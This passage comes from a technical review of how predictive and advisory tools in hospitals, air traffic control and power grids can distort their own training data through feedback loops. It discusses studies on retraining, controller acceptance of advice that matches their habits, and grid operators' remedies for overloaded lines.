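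Training on all past rounds together does not solve this problem. If every round and the original untreated data set are the same size, the score goes from 40% to 30%, 26.7%, 30%, 28%, 30%, 28.6% and so on. Because the treatment threshold is 30%, doctors still alternate between treating and not treating, and the observed risk still jumps between 20% and 40%, even though the score on a dashboard appears to have settled just below 30%.

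The swings depend on how sharply doctors respond to the score. Write *r* for the untreated risk, *e* for the fraction of that risk that treatment removes, *s* for the current score, and *t*(*s*) for the share of patients whom doctors treat at that score. The next score is

s_next = r(1 − e·t(s))

With a strict cut-off, *t* jumps from 0 to 1 at 30% and the score never settles. If doctors instead treat a steadily larger share of patients as the score rises, from none at 0 to all at 40%, then with *r* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5 the scores run 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and settle at about 26.7%. The score returns to its settled value after a small disturbance whenever a one-point change in one score moves the next by less than one point.

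Liley and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth responses, repeated naive updating leads scores either to settle at values that predict their own effect or to swing between two values. The settled score of 26.7% can still mislead. It exactly matches the observed death rate, so comparing predictions with outcomes reveals no error, but the patients' untreated risk is still 40%.

The two mechanisms bias monitoring reports in opposite directions. Warnings look more accurate than they are when wrong predictions become labels, and less accurate when treatment succeeds. Adam and colleagues propose testing for the first mechanism by checking whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted rises after release. If both mechanisms operate, their effects on that share could partly cancel out and the test could miss them.

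### Simulated retraining at two hospital systems

Vaid and colleagues simulated the second mechanism with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. For each prediction problem, they split the data into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next by changing some recorded outcomes as if its warnings had prevented them. They then retrained the model on the changed records. The key setting was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that prevented the predicted outcome.

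At the lowest nonzero rate, 5%, retraining once cut the specificity of a model that predicted intensive care deaths from 0.44 to 0.27. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Because the researchers reset the threshold after each update so that the model still caught 90% of deaths, the damage appeared as false alarms rather than missed deaths. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings.

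They also simulated two situations that involve more than one model. In the first, a hospital used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and engineers later used the hospital's records to build a model that predicts deaths. In the second, both models ran at once, and acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other prediction outdated.

| Situation | Measure | No influence | Low influence | High influence |
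|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death model retrained, average of all rounds | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 (5%) | 0.41 (50%) |
| New death model after kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 (5%) | 0.54 (50%) |
| Both in use: kidney predictions | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 (10%) | 0.33 (75%) |
| Both in use: death predictions | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 (10%) | 0.35 (75%) |

The percentages in the first two rows are effective intervention rates, and those in the last two are the share of correct warnings that changed a patient's care, whether or not the outcome changed. Effective accuracy counts only predictions that were still valid when someone could act on them. The final version of the study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the study found a relative loss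 of 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining.

The first two rows raise doubt about the cause. Vaid and colleagues write that the damage was directly proportional to the use and usefulness of the model. Yet raising the rate tenfold, from 5% to 50%, increased the average loss in the first row only from 0.12 to 0.19. One possible reason is that the researchers also included "neglect" in the retraining runs. In 1% of the cases where the model correctly predicted survival, they changed the outcome to death, as if reassured staff had overlooked the patient. If 10% of patients die, the 5% setting changes about 4.5 labels per 1,000 patients through successful treatment and neglect changes about 4 more, so nearly half of the changed labels at this lowest setting may come from neglect.

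The second row matters for any organisation that uses several models. The kidney model changed only 18 outcomes in training data that contained 1,074 deaths, and the team building the death model might not have known that the kidney model existed. In a control room, a tool that helps operators prevent overloads could similarly distort the data another department uses to forecast equipment failures.

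Studies in working hospitals have provided a useful baseline but have not measured a feedback loop. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models that predicted laboratory results at Stanford Health Care in January and February 2023, without showing clinicians the predictions. All 12 had an AUC between 1 and 8 points lower than in tests on older data. Feedback could not have caused the drop, because nobody saw the predictions. The likely causes included changes in the data and mismatches between the training database and the live one. A hospital that measured such a drop only after clinicians began using a model could easily blame a feedback loop. A silent trial distinguishes these other causes from feedback, but as Adam and colleagues point out, it cannot show how the model will behave once people respond to it.

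Some evidence comes from a system in use outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite Malik's (2020) analysis of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly after overestimates.

### When a loop amplifies an error, preserves it or lets it fade

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) derives a limit on how far a bias can grow. In each round, the training data gains *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. A bias measure φ(*x*, *y*) assigns a number to each input *x* with its label *y*. In the worked example with responses A and B, φ could be 1 when the label is A and 0 when it is B, so its average is the share of examples labelled A.

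Their condition for stability is *consistent calibration*. A training method meets it with error δ if the average of φ over the model's own labels stays within δ of its average in the training data. This has to hold for any pattern of labels on the same kind of inputs, averaged over random training sets of a given size. If δ also does not grow as the data set grows, the model's bias can never move further from that of the original human labels than

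((m + k)/m) · δ

where δ is the calibration error at the initial size of the data set. A simplified case, in which each model learns only from the latest round, shows where the limit comes from. Let *b*ₜ be the distance between model *t*'s bias and the bias of human labels. A fraction R = k/(m + k) of the training data carries over the previous model's bias, and the new model adds at most δ:

bₜ ≤ R · bₜ₋₁ + δ

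If every model adds the full δ, the total approaches δ(1 + R + R² + …) = δ/(1 − R), which is the same limit. The simplified case also shows when an error grows and when it fades:

| | Later models add no bias (δ = 0) | Every model adds bias (δ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| People label some new data independently (R < 1) | An old error fades | The error can grow, but only up to δ/(1 − R) |
| The previous model labels all new data (R = 1) | An old error stays the same | The error can grow until one label takes over |

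If people independently label half the records in each retraining round, a 10-point error from one bad release shrinks to 5 points, then 2.5. Retraining moves the model back towards what people would have chosen without it, so it can remove the model's mistakes but still preserve every error that operators accept out of habit.

The size of δ depends on how a model handles uncertainty. A model that always gives its best guess exaggerates the majority choice, as in the face-judging experiment. In the worked example, this makes δ 40 percentage points. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit on the bias is then 80 points, which is too high to be useful because A's share can rise by only 40. Taori and Hashimoto show that a model can avoid this exaggeration by sampling its answers. If two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors, such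 a model labels a random two-thirds as nurses, which keeps the original proportions.

Their experiments on images and text mostly fit the theory. With images that were 50% dogs and a δ close to zero, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 points when models labelled 80% of the new data. Overall accuracy also improved because the data set was growing. In another set of images, 70% of the people had the label "female", but the first model predicted it 90% of the time. After 16 rounds this rose to 97%, or to 95% when people labelled half of the new images. One text experiment exceeded the predicted limit. When a language model searched for the most likely wording, its output went from 2.5 quotation marks per passage to 5.7 in 13 rounds. With sampling, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

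Operators would be unlikely to accept advice drawn at random, but a tool could get a similar benefit by showing that operators chose A in 60% of similar cases and B in 40%, instead of showing only A. None of these studies tested that display.

The limit also assumes that the *m* human labels stay independent of the model. If operators' own habits drift towards the model's output, as participants' did in the face-judging experiment, choices that are recorded as independent partly repeat that output. The true *m* is then smaller than the recorded number, and the limit is higher.

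Veprikov describes the loop more generally, as a rule that turns one distribution of data into the next:

f_{t+1} = D_t(f_t)

In the main application, *f*ₜ is the probability density of the model's errors at step *t*, meaning the recorded values minus the predictions. *D*ₜ stands for everything that happens between two steps: drawing a sample, training, showing predictions and recording what users do. The central theorem applies when a curve of fixed shape bounds the errors:

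f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t^n · |g(ψ_t · x)|

Here *x* is an error with *n* components, *g* is a fixed function with a finite integral, and ψₜ is a non-negative number that measures how tightly the errors cluster around zero. The errors shrink to zero as ψₜ grows without limit, and spread out without limit as ψₜ falls to zero. In the special case where only the width of the error curve changes, the errors persist unchanged if ψₜ settles at a positive constant.

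Simulations with artificial data and linear regression produced all three results. They varied two parameters, usage and adherence. Usage is the probability that a prediction influences a new record. Adherence describes how closely users follow the prediction, and a *smaller* value means they follow it more closely. With usage 1 and adherence 0, every new record was an exact copy of a prediction and the errors vanished. With usage 1 and adherence 3, users responded to every prediction with a lot of random variation, and the errors spread. With usage 0.1 and adherence 0.9, the errors stayed about the same.

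The most misleading result is that the errors vanish. The simulation measured error against records that the model had helped create, so an error of zero means only that the model matches its own past output. The same is true of the rising agreement rate in the worked example.

### A comparison group without the model's advice

As one remedy, Liley and colleagues discuss keeping a random group of patients whose care the score does not influence, and updating the model from that group. In the 40% example, the group's death rate stays at 40% in every round, so the retrained model keeps predicting 40% and doctors keep treating everyone else. The group has to be large enough to estimate the death rate precisely. With 100 patients, the 95% margin of error around 40% is almost 10 points, which barely rules out a risk below the treatment threshold.

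The ethical objection is that the hospital withholds help it believes to be effective. If 100 of every 1,000 patients go without advice and therefore without treatment, 40 of them die instead of 20. Adam and colleagues object on practical grounds to randomising the model's decisions, because clinicians may lose trust in a system that treats two similar patients differently and so reject it.

In the example, using a comparison group leads to fewer deaths than careless retraining but more than keeping the first model. The group causes 20 extra deaths per round, careless retraining causes an average of 100 (200 in every second round), and keeping the first model causes none. A comparison group is therefore justified only where patients or treatments change enough to make an unchanged model unsafe, and only if a smaller group or another method could not detect the change.

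Another reply is that a hospital may not yet know whether the advice helps patients, which makes withholding it easier to justify. Corbin and colleagues argue that finding out may require a randomised comparison. Their software can randomly choose which predictions clinicians see. Analysts then weight each case by how likely it was to be hidden or shown, so if the system hides one prediction in ten, each hidden case counts ten times. The system could hide predictions less often for high-risk patients, but if it never does so, the hidden cases contain no information about those patients.

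Where clinicians see a warning only above a set score, Corbin and colleagues suggest comparing patients just above and just below it, such as those who score 31% and 29% in the example. No patient loses a warning they would otherwise have triggered, which answers most of the ethical objection, but the comparison measures the warning's effect only near the threshold.

### Modelling the treatment and marking influenced records

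Engineers can instead record who received treatment and estimate the untreated risk. If treatment removes a fraction *e* of the risk, the untreated risk is the observed risk divided by (1 − *e*). In the example, 20% divided by 0.5 gives the correct 40%. But the result is sensitive to errors in *e*. If the engineers believe that treatment removes only 30% of the risk, they calculate 28.6%, which is below the threshold, and treatment stops again.

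If doctors treat every patient above the threshold, the hospital cannot estimate *e* from its own recent records, because they contain no similar untreated patients for comparison. This is the loss of action coverage described in the worked example. A clinical trial could provide an estimate if its patients resemble the hospital's. Adam and colleagues consider some of Liley and colleagues' remedies impractical because those remedies require a model of the interventions.

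The third remedy is to mark every record that a prediction influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people predictions affect. Engineers can then use the mark as an input to the next model or leave the marked records out of its training data. Vaid and colleagues tried both approaches, which mostly restored one measure of precision in the retraining runs but did not restore specificity. The approaches made no noticeable difference when the new death model followed a heavily used kidney model.

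Adam and colleagues had more success by dropping every new record in which the model had predicted death. This worked almost as well as an ideal filter that removed only the false labels. Their simulation favors the method because false labels occur only among patients the model flagged, and the original training data still contains examples of real deaths. If warnings prevent deaths, dropping the flagged patients removes most of the recent evidence about high-risk cases.

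False labels are hard to find afterwards if the records are unmarked. Adam and colleagues tested three methods that rank records by how suspect they look, including one that drops the predictions the model was least confident about. On a set of credit records, none of them found the model's errors better than chance. A false label that agrees with the model's prediction doesn't stand out as an error, so the log has to store the advice when the tool gives it.

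### Which assumptions hold in plants and networks

Vaid told Mount Sinai that the findings apply equally outside health care. The first mechanism is probably stronger in a control room, because a tool that learns from operators' choices picks up an error whenever an operator accepts wrong advice, while a false prediction in a hospital corrupts the outcome label only if it causes a death. In the control room, the probability *p* is the rate at which operators follow wrong advice. The log can also record both needless actions and wrongly omitted ones as correct.

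The second mechanism is the outcome loop described earlier, so it affects tools that learn from outcome labels, such as those that forecast overloads or equipment failures. Training on outcome labels instead of operators' choices removes the most direct way for errors that operators accepted to get back into the training data, but these labels are safe to use only with a record of what the operator did.

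Engineers have one advantage over doctors in that they can often simulate what would have happened without the action, as Donnot and colleagues did for the French grid. For a line overload, the simulation can replace a comparison group without putting anyone at risk. Simulation works less well for processes that are hard to model, such as slow wear in a pump.

Comparison groups are harder to set up in a plant than in a hospital. The hospital simulations treat patients as separate cases, but switching one line in a grid changes the flows on others. An operating company would have to randomise by decision or by shift, and the effects of one shift could carry over into the next. Adam and colleagues and Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the model's output changes the labels but not the inputs, whereas in a water tank today's advice changes tomorrow's level, which is an input.

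Rare events are a further obstacle. About one in ten of the intensive care patients died, so a model has many examples of the outcome it must predict. If a dangerous event follows one control-room decision in 10,000, a comparison group needs about 100,000 decisions to contain ten such events. The distance to an operating limit, such as the spare capacity on a line an hour later, is a more practical outcome label because engineers can measure it after every decision.

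## Air traffic control advice trained on controllers' own solutions

The safety margin of an air traffic controller's decisions is easy to measure. Between airports, controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict when their predicted paths would break both limits at once. The controller resolves the conflict by telling one or both pilots to turn, change altitude or change speed. The separation distance of a solution is the smallest horizontal distance between the two aircraft.

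Suppose two aircraft at the same height and speed are each 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross at a right angle. If neither changes course, they collide. If one turns at once by an angle θ to pass behind the other, the separation distance in nautical miles is

40(1 + sin θ − cos θ) / √(2 + 2 sin θ)

A 10-degree turn gives 4.9, just under the limit, while 15 degrees gives 7.4 and 20 degrees gives 9.8. The controller could also turn the other aircraft, turn both slightly or slow one down. Several of these solutions are safe, and the best one depends on how the controller weighs fuel, delay and workload.

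This freedom of choice has caused trouble for software that proposes solutions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes small trials of CORA, a European tool that offered a ranked list of solutions based on controllers' rules of thumb. Controllers spent a lot of time searching the list for the solution they preferred. Preferences also varied by place, with controllers in Lisbon tending to change an aircraft's heading and those in Malmö its altitude.

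Westin proposes conformance as the remedy. Conformance is how closely a system's solution and apparent reasoning match the controller's own. When conformance is high, the system recommends what that controller would probably have done anyway.

### Controllers who judged their own solutions

A European project called MUFASA tested whether controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own solutions. The researchers recorded what controllers did and later showed it to them as the output of an automated adviser, although no algorithm had produced it.

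Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first resolved conflicts in short simulated scenarios without advice. Two weeks later they worked through the same traffic with advice. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and no controller reported recognising a replay. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but safe ones. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

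The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. The 56.6% roughly measures *c* from the worked example among professionals, because it is the rate at which they followed a solution they had not chosen themselves. It is rough because the researchers had told them the advice would always resolve the conflict, so they had less reason to resist it than they would in a real control room.

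Traffic levels affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. If so, acceptances from busy periods are weaker evidence that the advice was good, but they count the same as any others in a log that records only the click.

Controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions (64 of 256). TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page gives the count as 61.

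### Why controllers rejected themselves

Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated these rejections in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). Five experienced controllers and nine trainees in Sweden each resolved the same right-angle conflict four times without knowing it was repeated.

Whether the participants were consistent depended on how the researchers described a solution. For example, turning aircraft A behind B and turning B in front of A are different commands, but both leave A passing behind B. Ten of the 14 participants solved the conflict the same way every time according to at least one of the four descriptions the researchers tried.

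Other results were less clear. After choosing which aircraft to move, 11 of the 14 participants made the same choice at least three times out of four about whether to pass it behind or in front of the other one. If they had all chosen at random, about nine would be expected to do so, since the chance for each is five in eight. Westin's later analysis of all the MUFASA data found that controllers were consistent in broad strategy but not in details such as the direction or size of a turn.

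An engineer setting up imitation learning has to choose how precisely to record controllers' actions. If the log stores exact headings, controllers will look inconsistent and the model will have few examples of each action. Recording only which aircraft passed behind the other will make controllers look consistent, but the model cannot then learn how much room they left.

The rejections may have causes other than inconsistency. Westin and colleagues report that the "own" solutions in MUFASA were a mixture of exact copies and averaged patterns. When a controller had tried one solution and then changed it, the researchers kept the first. Some controllers may therefore have rejected a solution they had already abandoned. A training log that stores an operator's first command but not the correction would contain the same error.

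The display can also change what controllers prefer. In the trainee group, a display that showed the effect of changing speed led to somewhat more speed changes, mainly among three people. Solutions recorded with one display may therefore not represent what the same people would choose with another.

The Shannon controllers rejected a quarter of their own earlier decisions, although the traffic was the same and the solutions were safe. An engineer who treated these rejections as corrections would have marked those safe decisions as wrong.

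Accepting a suggestion did not reliably mean approving of it, either. The five experienced controllers in Sweden accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, yet two people said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One commented that there had been no reason to distrust it.

### Personal, group and optimised advice in MAHALO

A later European project, MAHALO, set out to replace the replays with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues report its main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, but the analysis excludes two whose data were faulty. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that prompted them to respond to its solutions for two of those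 scenarios, A and B.

The agent gave three kinds of advice:

- personal advice, meant to match the individual controller
- group advice, from a neural network trained on the controllers' pooled solutions
- optimised advice, from a system that used no controller data and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest possible detour

The researchers could not train the personal models reliably. The network sorted turns into 16 classes, so each controller's 36 choices gave an average of about two examples per class. Most controllers also varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. The researchers instead looked for patterns in each controller's repeated solutions themselves and built the personal advice from those, so MAHALO did not test a model that had learned an individual controller's habits. The group model had enough data, with 720 solutions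 for the Italian version and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which also included the Italian data.

Personal models may be feasible with simpler tasks or more consistent people. In an earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues cite, networks trained on 12 individual novices predicted their choices better than networks trained on the whole group. The individual networks worked best for the most consistent novices.

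Controllers could accept MAHALO's advice as given or change it, and in Sweden they could also reject it outright. They then rated how far they agreed with it. The results differed by site and scenario:

| Site and scenario | Separation distance in optimised advice (nautical miles) | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | No overall difference | No overall difference |
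| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal, group | Optimised |

In Italian scenario A, controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. On average they changed its separation distance by 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In Swedish scenario A they changed the personal advice less, by 0.70 nautical miles compared with 2.02 for the optimised advice. This is partly because the researchers had given the system different options in each country, so its optimised advice was to turn early with small margins in Italy and later with large margins in Sweden.

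Westin and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that personalisation makes a system more acceptable. The European Commission's project summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, more cautiously reports that the effect was not always in the same direction. A summary by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that funded the work, also lists lower workload as a result. The experiment found a workload effect in only one of the four combinations of site and scenario, and even there no two kinds of advice differed significantly.

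Separation distance explained some of the variation. The researchers split the controllers at each site by how close their usual distance was to the one in the optimised advice. Controllers whose usual distance was closer generally responded better to the advice. In Italian scenario B, with the fullest explanation, this group's median change to the advised distance was zero, compared with 2.57 nautical miles for the other group.

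This pattern is plausible but not firmly established. The closer and farther groups can be compared in 84 ways, across seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of site and scenario. Eleven of these comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and one of the eleven contradicted the pattern.

More explanation did not raise acceptance. It had no significant overall effect, and responses tended to become less favourable as it increased. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that other traffic blocked, and the highest added a text that included the intended separation distance. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail made it easier for controllers to see that the advice left more or less space between aircraft than they preferred. That is a reasonable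 use of an explanation, and a team that judged its explanations by acceptance rates would remove the ones that helped controllers notice advice they disagreed with.

### Why acceptance cannot measure safety

In MUFASA, controllers accepted their own solutions 18 percentage points more often than their colleagues' solutions. Both kinds were safe, so the gap measures familiarity. An acceptance rate cannot separate familiarity from quality in a working system either, because controllers would also be more likely to accept unsafe advice that matched their habits. Westin acknowledges that apparently good behaviour can conceal poor performance, and the 2015 paper states that conformance "says nothing about the quality of decisions".

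Agreement ratings do not solve the problem, because they still measure the advice against what the controller prefers. They do capture some disagreement that acceptance misses. Bonelli, Borst and colleagues point out in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* that time pressure can force a controller to accept a solution without agreeing with it.

Researchers who train models on controllers' choices similarly judge them by how well they predict those choices. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, recorded eight controllers resolving conflicts in a simulated Singapore sector, then trained personal and group models on the results. An earlier paper from the same work, *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, reports 95.1% and 93.7% accuracy in predicting which aircraft a controller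 would move. These models reproduced individual habits better than MAHALO's personal models did, but their accuracy doesn't measure whether those habits were good.

Guleria also asked controllers to choose between solutions, and they picked ones that matched their own strategy in over 70% of scenarios. Guleria treats this as evidence that controllers accept conformal advice more readily. They preferred something else in the remaining scenarios (up to 30%), which is close to the rate at which the Shannon controllers rejected their own solutions.

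A model can match the recorded choices almost perfectly and still be unable to do the task. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that learned by imitation. It picked the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0% of 5,000 recorded moments it had not seen, but in flight it completed none of 60 missions. It had learned to repeat its previous command, because an expert's next command is nearly always close to the last one.

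The researchers found the cause by replacing one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the previous command changed the speed the model ordered by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the destination changed it by only 0.01. Engineers could run this test on a control-room model before release because it requires no outcome labels or live plant. If an air traffic model's advice hardly changes when the other aircraft moves, the model has not learned to resolve conflicts, even if it predicts controllers' choices well.

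Separation distance measures safety more directly, but only if the log records the distance itself. Westin counted breaches of the 5-mile limit and found none in the test conflicts, but that count doesn't distinguish a solution with 5.1 nautical miles of separation from one with 10. In Swedish scenario B, controllers whose habits were far from the optimised advice cut its separation distance by a median of 3.24 nautical miles, from a planned 10.5. The result was still legal, but a model trained on their edits would propose less separation next time, so the safety margin can shrink without any single decision breaking a rule.

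The MAHALO team's guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommend judging personalised systems against independent performance indicators, even where controllers have stable habits. For air traffic, these could include separation distance, extra distance flown and new conflicts with other aircraft. New conflicts matter because some controllers in MUFASA's early trials resolved one conflict by creating another.

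*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that reproduces the assessment course for trainees at NATS, the main British air traffic service. Human trainees usually pass the course after about five months of full-time instruction. It tests whether an AI agent can do the job, so an agent can pass with solutions that no controller in the log would have chosen. Qualified controllers can also replay an agent's simulated shifts, inspect its planned manoeuvres, take over individual aircraft and comment on its decisions.

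### Whether advice should match habit

Westin and colleagues defend conformance mainly for urgent decisions that have no agreed best answer. If several solutions are safe, they see little benefit in a system that recommends a different one from the controller's. Disagreement takes time when controllers have the least of it, and changing the advice adds work. CORDIS notes that automated advice gives controllers a new task, comparing the system's plan with their own. This comparison is quick when the two plans already match.

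They also argue that controllers can't learn to trust a tool they refuse to use. In their 2015 paper, they propose starting with advice that closely matches each controller's habits, then gradually moving it towards better solutions as trust grows. This would deliberately change how controllers work. It could serve as training if engineers have evidence from outside the log that the new solutions are better. Without that evidence, the same method could gradually move controllers towards worse solutions.

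Westin adds that a model of an expert's rules can be more reliable than the expert, because it applies them the same way every time. This consistency is a drawback when the rule is only a tendency. Suppose half of the controllers at a centre choose solution A in 70% of similar conflicts and the other half choose it in 30%. A personal model recommends each controller's usual choice. If controllers follow the recommendation in half of the cases where they would have chosen differently, the first group's share of A rises to 85% and the second group's falls to 15%.

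Across the centre, A's share is 50% before and after, so a manager who monitored only the total would see no change, even though every controller now made their usual choice more often. The effect of group advice would be easier to detect, because it pushes everyone towards the same choice and so changes the total, as in the worked example. Detecting entrenchment from personal advice requires tracking each controller separately.

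Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO retrained a model on controllers' responses, so entrenchment here is an inference. CORDIS warns that personalised advice may drive operators to solve problems in a particular way. MAHALO's advice always moved only one aircraft, while four of the 14 participants in the 2015 study consistently moved both. If controllers accept the one-aircraft advice because it is convenient, the log will cover a narrower range of actions.

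Conformance also gives controllers fewer chances to notice a better solution, because those who see only their own method have nothing to compare it with. Westin accepts that advice that departs from habit may sometimes do more for safety and performance, provided the system can explain why the usual solution is unsuitable. Cocchioni and colleagues similarly argue that a system should look for the best solution and adjust it to the individual where appropriate, but should not make mimicry its main goal.

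One compromise, suggested by Westin and colleagues, is to let controllers adjust the separation distance while the system optimises the rest. Personalising a single setting also has a safety advantage that they do not discuss. Engineers can set a minimum distance and see when controllers keep lowering the setting, whereas a habit spread through a neural network's parameters is hard to inspect.

Trainers could use MUFASA's method to check whether controllers' habits are becoming more fixed. They would give each controller the same conflict several times in a simulator, rotated and without advice, before the tool goes into use and at intervals afterwards. If a controller who once used three solutions now uses one, the tool may be the cause, although experience alone can have the same effect. Comparing these controllers with others who have not yet received the tool would help to distinguish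 the tool's effect from that of experience.

Having controllers regularly work without advice would serve a similar purpose on live shifts. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) suggests rotating roles and keeping controllers in hands-on practice as agents enter the control room, so that they can still judge when an agent's actions are appropriate. Working without advice would also add solutions to the log that no advice had prompted at the time.

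## Power grid tools that copy dispatchers or simulated experts

Before anyone acts on a suggestion, grid engineers can use a simulator to calculate how much power would flow through each line after the proposed change. A tool that learns from dispatchers, the operators who run a grid from its control room, therefore doesn't have to rely on their approval as evidence that a suggestion won't overload a line. The simulator can screen out bad suggestions, but it can't prevent the tool from offering fewer kinds of good ones over time.

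### What a dispatcher does about an overloaded line

Each power line has a thermal limit, the most current it can carry without overheating. If the current stays above the limit, protective equipment disconnects the line. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of these failures can cause a blackout.

A remedial action is a change that relieves an overload or prevents an expected one. The cheapest kind changes the grid's topology, or how its parts connect. A substation often has two busbars, metal conductors to which lines, generators and consumers attach. Moving a line from one busbar to the other reroutes power at almost no cost. The more expensive option is redispatch, in which the grid company pays some power stations to produce more and others to produce less.

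Dispatchers also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together carry 240. Each carries 80, so none is overloaded, but if one fails, the other two must carry 120 each. The dispatcher therefore has to act before any line exceeds its limit, for example by sending 40 megawatts along another route.

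Each remedy has its own deadline, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call the last time to decide. It is the moment when the action must take effect, minus the time it takes to carry out. If a line will overload at 9:00 and a power station needs two hours to start, the dispatcher must order the start by 7:00. Switching takes far less time, so the dispatcher can wait for a better forecast.

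### RTE's proposal to imitate dispatchers

Donnot and colleagues used simulations to search the French operator RTE's records for the first half of 2012 and found 3,266 different switching actions that would each have removed an overload. Of the 2,008 lines that overloaded in the simulations, 964 had at least one such action.

The researchers left the N-1 rule out of this search because testing the loss of every line would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation. They counted a grid as unsafe only if a line exceeded 95% of its thermal limit with everything else working. In the example with three lines, each line carries 80% of its limit, so the search would find no problem and would not count the dispatcher's precaution as a remedy. A model trained on the results would have few examples of the preventive work that the N-1 rule requires.

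The proposed tool would work in stages:

1. Standard software finds a security problem.
2. A model trained on past remedies predicts the substation where a dispatcher would act.
3. The tool tries every possible switching action at that substation, using a fast approximation of the power flows.
4. Accurate simulators check that a promising action solves the problem and causes no new one elsewhere.
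5. The dispatcher sees the result. If the search fails, the tool reports that this substation is probably not worth exploring.

This design copies dispatchers' choice of substation but not exactly what they do there. It can show an action that no dispatcher has ever taken if the action is at a substation where dispatchers often act, but it doesn't show a good remedy at a substation where they rarely do. Donnot and colleagues mention searching several likely substations instead of one, which would reduce the problem but take more computing time.

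They also suggest retraining the models overnight or at weekends as the grid changes. The proposal doesn't separate the choices dispatchers made on their own from those they made on the tool's advice, so each accepted suggestion would make the model more likely to pick the same substation again.

RTE's 2017 paper was a research proposal. The researchers had built and tested only the fast approximation, whose errors were about 1% to 2% on two small standard test grids. They had not yet trained the model that would imitate dispatchers. After imitation, they planned to train the tool by trial and error in a simulator, as DeepMind had done with its Go program AlphaGo, so that it could outperform the dispatchers it imitated.

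### Imitating a simulated expert

Later researchers mostly replaced the dispatcher with a simulated expert, a program that picks actions by fixed rules. Such a program can label any number of examples, and researchers know exactly why it chose each action. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, tested this approach on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Two of the three work at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid.

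The two experts act only when some line reaches 97% of its limit. The greedy expert simulates every possible switching action and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load. The N-1 expert also simulates the loss of individual lines and picks the action with the best worst case. It skips lines whose loss made the grid almost impossible to operate, so even this expert does not enforce the full N-1 rule.

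The researchers trained a neural network on 196,477 of the experts' decisions. On decisions it had not seen, it chose the same action as the expert 76.4% of the time. They then let it run the grid, one day at a time, and counted the days that ended without a failure:

| What controls the grid | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, unplanned outages | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
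| Nothing | 59.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy expert | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 seconds |
| N-1 expert | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 seconds |
| Neural network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 seconds |
| Network with simulator check | 99.0% | 89.6% | 0.011 seconds |
| Network with check, and N-1 expert during overloads | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.093 seconds |

In the unplanned-outage tests, the greedy expert stood in for the N-1 expert while a line was out.

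The network's choices differed from its teachers' on almost a quarter of decisions, but it still completed 96% of days because several actions often work equally well. The drone controller in the previous section had 98% agreement but completed no missions. Agreement with an expert is therefore a poor guide to performance.

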